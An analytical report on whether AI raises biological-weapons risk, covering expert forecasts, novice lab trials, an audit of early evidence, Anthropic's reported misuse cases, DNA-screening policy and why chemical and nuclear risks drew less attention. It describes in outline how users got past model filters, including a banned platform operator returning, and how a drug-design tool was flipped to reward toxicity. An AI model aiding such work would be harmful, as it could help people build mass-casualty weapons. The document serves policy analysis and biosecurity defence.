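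Breivik resembles the person AI companies worry about more than a Soviet factory does, since he worked alone, in secret and without an institution. But he made an explosive, which doesn't have to be kept alive as a culture does. Living cultures die or become contaminated, and contamination sometimes defeated even the American and Soviet programmes. Breivik is also only one successful case, and nobody knows how many people read the same material and gave up.

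Breivik also had no language model. If the internet was enough for him, the barrier may already be lower than the sceptics think, but that is no evidence that AI lowers it further.

Brent and McKelvey's evidence about AI itself comes from conversations with three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They asked the models for guidance on recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. However, no novice tried to follow the guidance, and sceptics dispute that a novice could.

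Biosecurity experts disagree partly over what "tacit knowledge" means. If it means tips that experts have not yet written down, a model can probably supply much of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that definition is too narrow because it leaves out what people learn only through practice or from working side by side. The main disagreement is over whether lacking this hands-on knowledge would be enough to stop a project, which people can test by giving novices written instructions and watching what they do. Active Site's trial partly supported each side, since more than half the novices kept human cells alive without a mentor but hardly any finished all the core tasks.

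Righetti consulted Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent while building his risk model. The model reduces much of their dispute to a single input, the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work. A reader who agrees with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect AI to raise that share much less than Righetti assumed, while one persuaded by the Breivik case might start from a higher share.

### Two surveys of experts

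Because there is so little direct evidence, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3% (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*). The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, and several other hypothetical abilities had a similar effect. If the annual risk stayed the same for ten years, 0.3% would add up to about 3% and 1.5% to about 14%.

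The experts also thought precautions would reduce the risk. They put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, but at 0.4% if companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. This is more hopeful than what either side of the tacit knowledge dispute usually says, because it means the danger depends heavily on things governments can change.

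Most respondents, both experts and forecasters, did not expect AI to match teams of virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio to compare OpenAI's o3 with such teams, and found that it had already matched them by April 2025.

Taken at face value, the experts' answers now implied a risk of 1.5%. But when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 people a similar question, the median was again 0.3%. This group included 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, which may explain some of the difference. Passing a test may also seem more alarming before a model does it than afterwards, when everyone can see that no epidemic has followed. If so, a conditional forecast is a poor basis for deciding in advance when to act.

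A median also doesn't show how far people disagree. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The figures cover accidents as well as attacks, so two people could give the same number for different reasons.

The same survey asked for predictions of the Active Site trial while its results were still unknown. These were the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

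| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. The groups were small, and none of the differences Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. However, the same ranking appeared in more than three quarters of their resamplings.

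The virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' main mistake was to think that nearly a third of beginners would succeed without AI. People who have done something for years may no longer notice what makes it hard. That is close to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's first premise, so the virologists' overconfidence about beginners is slight evidence for the tacit knowledge they seem to have overlooked.

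When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with only 5% of those without it, they put the risk at 0.7%. So they thought such trials mattered but did not think one trial was conclusive.

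How far an official should defer to experts depends on the question. A virologist is the right person to ask whether a protocol would work. Knowledge of viruses helps less in predicting how many beginners could follow it or how soon AI will pass a test, because those are questions about people and computers. The experts expected too much of AI in the laboratory but too little of it on written tests, so they were not uniformly alarmist. The case for relying on superforecasters instead is not strong, since they forecast one trial more accurately but were just as slow to foresee the virology result.

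### An audit of the evidence

In late 2023, a blogger who writes as 1a3orn examined the evidence behind the early warnings. *Propaganda or science*, posted on the forum LessWrong, follows up every citation about biological risk in a GovAI policy paper on whether developers should let anyone download their most capable models. 1a3orn wanted evidence that the models provided information people could not easily find elsewhere, and that lacking this information was a significant obstacle to making a weapon.

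None of the citations passed. Some led to statements by Anthropic, which had not published the data behind them. One led to a paper on language models and design tools in which Sandbrink called the risks largely speculative. The only experiment cited was the MIT class exercise, which had no comparison group, and 1a3orn found that other policy documents also relied on it. A newer SecureBio study also had no comparison group.

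Several replies objected that the GovAI paper was about future models, and a footnote stated that it was not claiming existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that this distinction deserved more attention, but answered that the paper recommended action soon and cited studies of current models in support. One of the paper's co-authors accepted the criticism of the biological evidence as valid.

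The audit also objected to the research's funding. Open Philanthropy had given SecureBio about $1.4 million and GovAI at least $5 million, and had also funded Sandbrink. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Either Open Philanthropy wanted the truth and the researchers had unluckily left out the control groups, or it wanted studies that would support a ban on open models and got them.

There is little evidence for the harsher explanation. One commenter pointed to work, also funded by Open Philanthropy, which argued that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk, and an employee of another grantee could not recall the funder ever asking for a particular result. Righetti, a former Open Philanthropy employee, later helped lead the Active Site trial, which published a result that the supposed campaign would not have wanted. The complaint about missing control groups is much better supported.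 In 2023, policy papers gave the impression of a body of research when there was hardly any.

A year later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed research on both language models and biological design tools and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the studies were at an early stage, were often speculative, and did not support the claim that existing systems had significantly increased the risk. It called for better methods and left open what future models might do.

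Brent and McKelvey wrote partly in answer to claims like this. Their paper came six months later but covered models that already existed when the review appeared. The two papers apply different standards of proof. The review examined whether anyone had shown an increase in risk, while Brent and McKelvey examined whether a model could explain the necessary steps. An official could accept both findings and still have to decide who bears the burden of proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found substantial uncertainty about the effect on real-world risk, because weapons require materials as well as knowledge and studies of uplift are hard to run.

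### Whether help to experts matters more

Much of this argument has focused on novices, which some people in biosecurity think is a mistake. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the danger depends on whom the tools help most. Experts should benefit from a better model before novices do, because they can discard bad answers. Companies that wait for a trial in which novices succeed may therefore learn about the danger late. Not all past attackers were novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees.

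The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose that one person in a million would attempt mass murder with a pathogen. At that rate, there would be 300 would-be attackers among 300 million people, but only 0.2 among 200,000 biologists with PhDs. This comparison assumes that both groups are equally likely to want to attack, and it leaves out the chance of success, which is higher for experts.

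Righetti's risk model includes all of these factors, and its central values suggest that each side is right about a different period. Biologists with laboratory PhDs account for about 74% of the annual risk from lone attackers without the hypothetical AI, but only 21% with it, because so many more graduates can then do the work. If these figures are right, help to experts matters most until AI can coach novices through the laboratory, and much less after that. Including states and large groups would give experts more weight in both periods.

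Trials with experts are harder to design, because a new postdoctoral researcher and a professor with twenty years in virology are hardly comparable. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the two results. Half the experts would start with the AI task. No published trial appears to have done this with experts in a wet lab.

Jason Kaelber, who engineers viruses, thinks AI already gives moderately skilled people meaningful help with altering known viruses. His argument in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026) is based more on design tools than on chatbots. For the comparable task of designing proteins that attach to a target, about one design in a thousand worked in 2022 and about half worked in 2025. However, he doubts that AI can invent an entirely new virus, and an attacker would still need specialised supplies.

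Kaelber criticises both people who expect AI to produce a civilisation-ending virus and biologists who dismiss the danger. He names two of these biologists, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, and says that both know AI and have experience designing synthetic viruses. So a lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

### The five misuse cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published in September 2026, was the first public account by an AI company of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons work. It described five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic did not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

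Two cases concerned research that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, researchers reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Some of these scientists were linked to military institutions. Anthropic's filters blocked the original request, and the company banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. In the other, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical, with data analysis and study planning.

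The other three cases met less resistance. In the first, a reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 write an entire grant application for poxvirus research, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design, in about an hour. In the second, a researcher built a catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones, with the stated aim of finding medicines. In the third, a researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had built its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, so the filters let most of this work through.

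Readers have interpreted the cases differently. Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed Anthropic's findings before their release, called them "chilling examples" in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, was more guarded. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* quotes him as calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation", because work on a vaccine can look a lot like work on a weapon.

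In an article reprinted by Portside, the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina presented the cases as proof that some people are already trying to do harm with AI, which is more than Anthropic claimed. But Jetelina was calmer about how much AI had helped them. It had sped up their access to knowledge, but someone would still have to grow and handle the pathogens for the foreseeable future. Jetelina also noted that viruses are seldom both very deadly and very contagious, and that this trade-off is hard, though not impossible, to get around.

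The need for physical work is a good reason to doubt that a novice with a chatbot could start a pandemic, but it offers little protection against the people in these cases. The poxvirus application described access to high-containment laboratories, and Anthropic thought the bird flu researcher's group probably had the virus. These people already had the tacit knowledge and equipment that the sceptics consider the real barriers.

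The cases therefore fit the view that experts benefit first, but the way Anthropic found them may have favoured that result. It searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of research institutions' accounts will mostly find researchers. Anthropic also did not compare the scientists' work with what they would have done without Claude, and for some the only difference might have been that they wrote their grant applications more slowly.

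Anthropic concluded that filters alone cannot separate harmful from beneficial work at this level, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would rather begin with export controls and inspections, which disrupt a covert programme whatever tools it uses. She wants any regulation of AI to be based on observing what scientists can do with it in real experiments. The five cases are a small start on gathering that evidence, but Anthropic could see only the part of the scientists' work that passed through Claude, not which experiments succeeded.

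## Why governments took up biological misuse

Governments acted while experts were still arguing about language models. By early November 2023 the US president had issued an order on AI that dealt with biological weapons, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration expressing special concern about biotechnology. The first controlled trials came out two months later. Governments may have moved quickly because officials could see what to do about biological misuse but had little idea what to do about misalignment.

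### Four features of a governable risk

On this view, governments prefer to address risks that have a human culprit, an existing ban, an agency in charge and a test someone can run. In 2023 biological misuse had all four, at least in rough form, while misalignment had almost none of them.

A person who deliberately releases a pathogen is a criminal, and governments already employ police officers, spies and prosecutors to deal with criminals. A misaligned AI would do harm that nobody intended, so there would be no one to deter. The closest thing to a culprit would be the AI's developer, and the same government probably wanted that developer to succeed.

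The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. In 1989 the United States made it a crime to possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Congress made such cases easier to prosecute after the anthrax letters of 2001. Officials could therefore present AI as a threat to a rule that almost everyone had accepted. No treaty or statute forbade building an AI with the wrong goals, and anyone drafting one would have had to define which goals were wrong.

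Agencies and established practices for dealing with biological misuse already existed too, whereas misalignment had no comparable history and no ministry responsible for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history in 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written software for checking DNA orders.

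Testability was the weakest of the four reasons. Officials could have a virologist assess what a model knew about virology, but in 2023 nobody had properly compared people working with and without a model. Misalignment was even harder to test for, because a system that concealed its goals might behave well throughout testing.

The presence of a culprit may not have mattered much in drawing governments to biological misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* observes that assessments of AI and biology have mostly dealt with deliberate misuse, although AI may also cause more accidents by bringing more inexperienced people into laboratories. A preference for culprits would explain the neglect of accidents, but so would the fact that accidents usually do less harm. Governments also regulate accidents, and can evidently do so without a malicious actor if they can inspect laboratories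 and withdraw grants. On 28 July 2026 the White House restricted "dangerous gain-of-function" research whatever the researchers' intentions, according to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes the same policy.

### What Amodei told the Senate

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023), the head of an AI company, gave the best contemporary statement of the government-preference explanation. He sorted AI's risks for the Senate subcommittee by how soon he expected them. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already occurring. Large-scale misuse, particularly of biology, might be two or three years away. Threats to humanity from highly autonomous systems would come later. He thought these threats were at least potentially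 real, but their "abstract and distant nature" made them hard to approach through policy. He suggested dealing first with more imminent risks, as practice for the later ones.

So Amodei was fitting his warning to what legislators could use. If others who worried about AI did the same, governments' preferences could have shaped the agenda even if no official stated them.

He also proposed to the senators that new models be required to pass safety tests before release, overseen by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which specializes in measurement. He said testing should give top priority to national security risks such as the misuse of biology, because they were both imminent and severe. The tests could also cover bias, misinformation and a system's capacity to escape control, which nonprofits were only beginning to learn how to measure.

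The hearing gave a rough indication of which AI risks senators would take up. Amodei and two other witnesses, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, had signed a statement about the threat of human extinction from AI. Reuters covered the hearing under the headline *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). The senators may simply have followed Amodei, who had devoted most of his testimony to risks two to three years away and had asked them to concentrate on those.

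### Washington and Bletchley in the autumn of 2023

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of their safety tests. The order gave three examples of the dangers such models might pose: making it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The last example concerns misalignment, but the order gave biology extra attention. The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A forum post, *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, explains that the order also called for rules on screening purchases of synthetic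 DNA. Those rules followed in April 2024 and applied to federally funded research.

Two days after the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), she used the phrase "existential threats of AI" for cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions. Philosophers like Bostrom and Ord had mostly used such language for an AI that escapes human control. Harris did not mention that scenario and applied the phrase to attacks by people.

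Harris moved on quickly to present harms. She asked whether the threat was not existential for a man imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, or for a woman whose abusive partner threatened her with deepfake pictures. She wanted the term "AI safety" to cover all of these harms, and announced a US AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models. Biology was thus one of many concerns on the AI safety agenda in 2023.

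The British government took up misalignment as well as misuse. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* gave loss of control and misuse equal prominence. The countries at the summit kept both in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which refers to deliberate misuse and to unintended problems of control. They expressed special concern about such risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments that signed were therefore able to act on risks that nobody causes deliberately, as well as on misuse.

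Officials treated misuse as a better-established risk than loss of control. A British paper published before the summit, which AIPressRoom quotes, called the likelihood of losing control of AI controversial among experts. But according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023), participants in the session on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and its equivalents made it slightly easier for unsophisticated people to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons. No controlled study yet supported even a slight effect.

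Critics thought the summit too narrow for a different reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who objected that the term "frontier model" took attention and regulation away from the models people were already using. These critics thought the focus on misuse and loss of control drew attention away from ordinary harms.

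### What survived the change of president

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The new administration disliked Biden's approach to AI and could drop whatever it wanted, so its policies are a useful test of whether government concern about biological misuse depended on that approach.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, giving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The AI Action Plan followed in July. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the plan encouraged CAISI and other agencies to evaluate models for biological risks and called for stricter DNA screening and a way for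 suppliers to share data. The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

| Risk | Federal policy in late 2023 | Federal policy after January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Developers report test results; order calls for DNA screening rules | CAISI tests models; stricter DNA screening |
| Cyberattacks | Developers report test results | CAISI tests models |
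| Loss of control | An example of danger in the reporting rule | Support for research on interpretability and control |
| Bias | Guidance and enforcement by agencies | Plan removes diversity from NIST's guidance |
| Misinformation | Work on labelling AI-made content | Plan removes it from NIST's guidance |

The preference explanation fits only part of this pattern. As it predicts, the administration kept tests for the risks with culprits and only research money for loss of control. But it doesn't explain why the administration dropped bias, which was among the most governable of AI's risks by the four features. Discrimination had long been illegal, agencies enforced the law, and researchers could measure bias in a model more easily than they could measure uplift.

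Biological misuse seems to have stayed on the US AI safety agenda in 2025 because neither party objected to it. The first Trump administration had promised to impede the misuse of the life sciences in its 2018 biodefence strategy. CSIS points out that even Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head and a long-standing opponent of AI regulation, accepted that bioweapons deserved special attention. By contrast, bias and misinformation had become partisan subjects by 2025, and no existing law or agency could prevent that.

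Newer test results could also explain why biology stayed on the agenda, since the Action Plan came out two months after Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But the administration's main measure, DNA screening, did not depend on AI. Biden had required it in an order about AI, and Trump asked for a new version on different grounds, in Executive Order 14292 on the safety of biological research (EBRC, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, 2025).

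Funding is a better test of a government's commitment than documents, and the administration's record on funding is weaker. CSIS warned that the administration had proposed cutting the budgets of both NIST and CAISI, the bodies that were supposed to do the work.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain made a similar change under a Labour government. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications. The examples he gave all involve people misusing AI, whether for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or child sexual abuse.

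In Parallel Parliament's record of proceedings, *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle says that the team's priorities have not changed and that other parts of his department deal with bias. Fortune (2025) quotes the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, making the same point. Others saw a change of direction. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute says he is deeply concerned. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, objected to the shift towards defence and national security.

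Hogarth was at least partly right, because biology and cyberattacks had been central to the British programme since 2023. The institute also continued to work on misalignment under its new name, launching a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. The change of name seems to have affected which risks ministers talked about more than which risks the staff studied.

The European Union is the clearest exception to governments' supposed preference for risks with a human culprit. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable ones to assess four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This gives loss of control the same status as weapons. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to comply with the AI Act, which is law, so it has more force than a declaration.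 By 2025 researchers had better tests for deception and autonomy than in 2023, and the Commission's AI Office had powers over developers. With both, a government can apparently take up a risk that has no human culprit.

### The letter on synthetic DNA

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their orders. Suppliers would have to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers were legitimate, and keep records so that investigators could trace a pathogen to its source. Makers of DNA synthesis machines would also have to screen. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, and the Institute for Progress organised the appeal. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the text and the signatories.

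The letter's signatories call the evidence on present risk "genuinely mixed", cite the models' success against virologists, and argue that the knowledge barrier may erode. They add that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. This wording allowed people who agree on little else to sign, among them the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and biosecurity experts including Esvelt, Inglesby, Relman and Sandbrink. Gerald Parker, Trump's former biosecurity chief, also signed.

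Josh Wentzel of FAI, whose job is to know what Congress will accept, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal was "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". His description is close to the preference explanation. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), which reprints the text, introduces screening as both pro-AI and pro-safety.

### Whether companies prefer rules for other industries

In the letter, leaders of AI companies warned about a danger that their products might increase. They proposed a duty for firms that sell DNA but asked nothing of AI companies. A cynic would expect this, since signing places no burden on an AI company and makes it look responsible.

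The companies' stated reasons are better than a cynical reading suggests. The letter calls screening one of the best understood and least disruptive measures available. Another argument comes from Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he warned that even if careful developers succeeded, someone could steal a model, build one or adapt a freely available one. A filter on Claude does nothing about a person using another company's model, but a check on DNA orders works regardless of which model, if any, the customer used.

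Larger firms in the industry that would bear the cost also want the rule. Executives of Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which make synthetic DNA, signed the letter. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, explains that leading suppliers have long wanted their competitors held to the same standard, because firms that screen voluntarily compete with firms that avoid the expense. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists industry support among the sources of the policy's momentum and regulatory capture among its dangers. A costly screening rule could protect established suppliers from newcomers, much as Vice President J.D. Vance has argued that AI regulation would protect large technology companies.

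Amodei's record is evidence against the idea that he generally prefers rules that burden others. In 2023 he asked for compulsory tests of AI models and told senators that strict standards might substantially slow AI development, and that this could be necessary. The other signatories' records would need to be examined separately, and one letter cannot show what each company says in private about rules for itself.

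The companies united behind the measure that burdened them least. The RAND proposals that Owens described in August 2026 contain nine measures, covering AI developers, biological tools and datasets, suppliers of materials, and public health. The leading companies have not all signed a comparable letter asking Congress to adopt the measures that would apply to them.

### What has become of the legislation

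Four months earlier, on 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had introduced the bill that Wentzel hoped to move. U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would have the Commerce Department write binding screening rules. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Members of both parties introduced a House bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) shows it in committee. A narrower bill, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 3029* (2026), got further. House leaders scheduled it for a floor vote in the week of 20 July, but it would only have NIST do research and help develop technical standards.

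The White House issued its new screening policy on 5 November, before Congress acted and fifteen months after the deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with NIST-verified software, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

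Private laboratories, companies and individuals remain outside it, because the government can enforce it only through its own funding. Such a gap matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker can seek it out. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, calls for more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030 and for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and each of these caught 90% of dangerous orders, a customer who placed such an order with a random supplier would have a 72% chance of being caught, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen could order from them with no chance of being caught. The paper therefore calls for policies that leave attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax, and NTI wants a law that covers every supplier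 for the same reason.

Experts welcomed the policy without much excitement. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (roughly, "the US issues new rules on synthetic DNA"; 王, 2026) reports that the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins considered screening just one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

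According to NTI, the Senate bill and H.R. 10197 were both still pending as of 12 November. The signatories of the June letter had asked Congress to act that session, but NTI was by then aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027 and will need new bills. Support from both parties, the AI companies, the DNA makers and the biosecurity experts had not been enough to make the proposal law.

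### Chosen or persuaded

Governments seem to have taken up biological misuse because outsiders persuaded them that it was serious, rather than because it suited them. If officials had led, they should have raised the subject with the companies first, but the known approaches came from outside government, before Biden's order and the British summit. Jason Matheny of RAND mentioned similar concerns to the Senate on 8 March 2023. Casagrande took Esvelt's test tubes to the White House that spring. In July, Amodei testified that Anthropic had recently briefed a number of US officials, who found the results disquieting. Even interest that seemed to arise inside Congress may have come partly from outside, since Open Philanthropy had helped pay for some of the fellows advising senators.

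Experts' warnings continued to influence politicians in 2026. Three weeks after the open letter, Senator Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, quoted its sentence about eroding knowledge barriers in a letter to the White House science office (Ossoff, 2026). He also described AI as capable of developing synthetic nucleic acid, which blurs the difference between designing a sequence and making one.

But officials did not act equally on the several warnings they had heard. They also had their own reasons to care about synthetic DNA. Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026) reports that a House committee had earlier raised concerns about GenScript, a gene synthesis company with ties to China. These politicians already accepted that biological weapons were dangerous and that the supply of DNA mattered. The outsiders added the claim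 that AI had made the danger more urgent.

One way to tell whether governments chose to take up biological misuse or were persuaded to is to look at what they did after reassuring results. The Biden administration went ahead with its screening rules three months after the two trials of January 2024, and the Trump administration tightened the rules after Active Site's trial. This looks like choice, but a sensible official who believed, as the signatories of the June letter did, that screening was worth having whatever AI could do would have done the same.

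## Why chemical and nuclear risks drew less attention

The best-known early demonstration that AI could help people make weapons involved chemistry. In March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT, scientists at a small American drug company reported that their software had proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Governments already grouped chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN, but AI companies began with pathogens, and most of the trials, hiring and legislation that followed were about biology.

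### What the toxic-molecule experiment showed

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 it was invited to tell a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons how people might misuse its methods. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes its scientists as saying that "the thought had never previously struck us".

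The company's software generated molecules and scored them, penalising predicted toxicity. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and his colleague Fabio Urbina changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead, and ran the program overnight on a 2015 Mac. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the results included a notorious nerve agent, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The scientists had asked for substances similar to the nerve agent but had not entered its exact structure, so its appearance is some evidence that the predictions were meaningful.

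Ekins and Urbina made none of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of methods for designing cancer drugs, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not that any of the new molecules was poisonous.

Critics doubted that this ease posed much of a threat. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) argued that anyone in the field already knew the score could be reversed. Software of this kind could not reliably tell whether a molecule was practical to make, and a weapon has to meet many requirements besides toxicity. Attackers also had little need for new agents when existing ones were deadly enough. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a sceptic who stresses the importance of tacit knowledge, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology readily led to weapons. The researchers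 who ran the experiment worried more about synthesis, because many companies make molecules to order and few checks would stop them from making a dangerous new one.

The experiment showed what skilled drug designers could do with a specialised tool, a kind of risk that biosecurity researchers later called "raising the ceiling". The fear that spread in 2023 was instead about untrained people using chatbots. The scientists did brief the White House science office, so officials heard a warning about AI and chemical weapons before most of the warnings about pathogens.

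### How the weapons differ

| | Biological | Chemical | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread beyond the target | Some pathogens pass from person to person | Harms only people who come into contact with it | Blast and fallout cover a wide area but do not multiply |
| Scarcity of materials | Falling, as DNA synthesis and laboratory kits get cheaper | Moderate, since many ingredients have industrial uses | Extreme, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium |
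| Existing controls | A treaty without inspectors, and partial screening of DNA orders | A treaty with inspectors, but few checks on made-to-order molecules | International inspectors and heavily guarded material |
| Dependence on information | Instructions help, but living cultures also take practised skill | A trained chemist can get far with instructions | General principles are public, but design details are secret |
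| Possible makers | Tens of thousands of people, by Righetti's estimate | Unknown, but there are many trained chemists | Ten states so far, including South Africa, which gave up its bombs, and no known private group |

Nuclear weapons drew little concern largely because the material needed to build them is scarce. A chatbot cannot supply enriched uranium, so even with excellent advice on the other steps, a small group would have almost no chance of building a weapon.

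It is harder to explain why chemical weapons drew less attention. Their ingredients are far easier to get than a nuclear bomb's, and written instructions probably take a chemist further than they take someone trying to grow a pathogen. The main reason to worry less about chemical weapons is that they are not contagious.

Anthropic said it concentrated on biology because of contagion and because materials had become easier to obtain. Neither reason puts biology first by itself. Materials for chemical weapons are also easier to obtain than nuclear materials, although chemical weapons are not contagious, and a nuclear bomb can kill enormous numbers of people without contagion. Only biology combines a worst case on that scale with materials that a small group might obtain.

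Anthropic (2026) applied similar criteria in its proposals to governments that June. It wanted developers' legal duties to focus on severe, hard-to-reverse risks that AI could plausibly pose in the near term. Its list included biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's scaling policy still includes chemical weapons, but its threshold for novel weapons covers only those that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, which killed millions of people. By common estimates, poison gas killed roughly 90,000 people in all of the First World War, so a chemical weapon seems unlikely to qualify.

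### Ranking by likelihood or by the worst case

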